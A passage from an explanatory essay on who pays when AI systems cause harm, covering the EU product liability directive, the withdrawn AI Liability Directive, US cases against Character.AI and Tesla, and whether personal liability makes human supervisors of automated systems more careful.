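The directive covers Tom's broken leg, his lost earnings and his private phone, but not his lorry if he uses it only for work. The port isn't liable under these rules unless it counts as a manufacturer, for example because it built the software for its own use or substantially modified the carrier.

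A breach of mandatory safety rules can also create a presumption of defect. If a high-risk AI system injured someone because its provider had ignored Article 14 of the AI Act, the victim could probably rely on this presumption. The postponement of Article 14 until December 2027 at the earliest therefore weakens the liability rules as well.

The directive covers products that manufacturers first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. A carrier already on the market before then stays under the old rules, even if it hits somebody in 2030. EU countries have to write the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's law applies from that day (Hesse 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

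### The gap for lost jobs and lost money

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. According to its recitals, discrimination and purely economic loss don't trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore strictly liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if it only loses their money.

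A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have partly filled this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law compensates. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and there is no proposal to replace it, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026).

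A rejected job applicant can still use discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Those facts are hard to get, and the withdrawn directive could have helped. But its recitals excluded harm from a human decision that had merely taken the AI's advice into account. The Commission reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human decision. This reasoning overlooks automation bias, and the exclusion would have left out many cases in which a recruiter or loan officer approves what the software suggests.

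On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to revive the proposal. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

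Neither argument quite addresses the gap. The new product rules already cover AI that injures people the way a faulty charger might. The AI Act punishes companies with fines, which don't compensate anyone.

Customers can try to protect themselves from losses by contract. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests that a supplier could show its human oversight is real by promising to pay if that oversight fails. Suppose each failure costs the customer €100,000, but the customer can prove only half of them. The supplier would have to promise €200,000 per proven failure to cover the average loss. Bauer's model suggests that courts in the United States and Austria would enforce only the actual loss, so the customer would recover half its losses on average.

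### Is AI a product in the United States?

American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

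In August 2025, a Miami jury ruled more directly on a human supervisor's fault. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and the car killed a woman standing beside the road and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in harm, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

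Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer whose defect had helped cause the same accident would owe the victims full compensation, however careless the driver had been. Florida's rule leaves victims worse off if the driver can't pay.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another person was at fault, so a company may blame the person supervising the system. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court.

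### Does personal liability make supervisors more careful?

People probably pay more attention when they have something to lose. The Uber safety driver might have watched the road if she had thought more about going to prison. Personal liability also gives supervisors a reason to refuse a job they can't do safely, provided they can refuse without losing their job. An airline captain can delay a flight because captains have final authority over the aircraft, but Nadia's only way to refuse might be to resign.

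Once the alert sounds, Nadia cannot react fast enough to avoid the collision, whatever penalty she faces. Perfect attention would reduce the speed of impact by only a few kilometres per hour. The designer could prevent the collision by triggering the alert at 30 metres instead of 10.

The threat of liability can also push people towards the wrong decision. If Nadia were liable for collisions but not for needless stops, she would have a reason to halt carriers too often. Doctors could instead have a reason to stop overriding medical AI. Crootof and colleagues relay an argument by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that once the AI performs well enough, a doctor who overrides it and turns out to be wrong could be liable for malpractice.

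Blaming the operator can also take pressure off the people who could fix the design. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone steering system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. The indicator showing which station was steering was so small that the helmsmen missed it. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. After surveying crews, the Navy later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

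Supporters of developer liability believe it would create a "race to the top" in safety. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a commentary, describes this argument as partly right. But the manufacturer can't fix everything. It controls the alert distance, while the port decides that one person should watch 12 carriers. Each should be liable for harm caused by its own choices. The same principle can justify holding a senior manager personally liable if they knew about the late alerts and had the budget to correct them.

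Supervisors should remain liable for harm their own carelessness caused. To find out whether Nadia's carelessness caused the collision, an investigator could replay the alert in a simulator for ten of her trained colleagues. If none of them could save Tom, she shouldn't have to pay for the collision.
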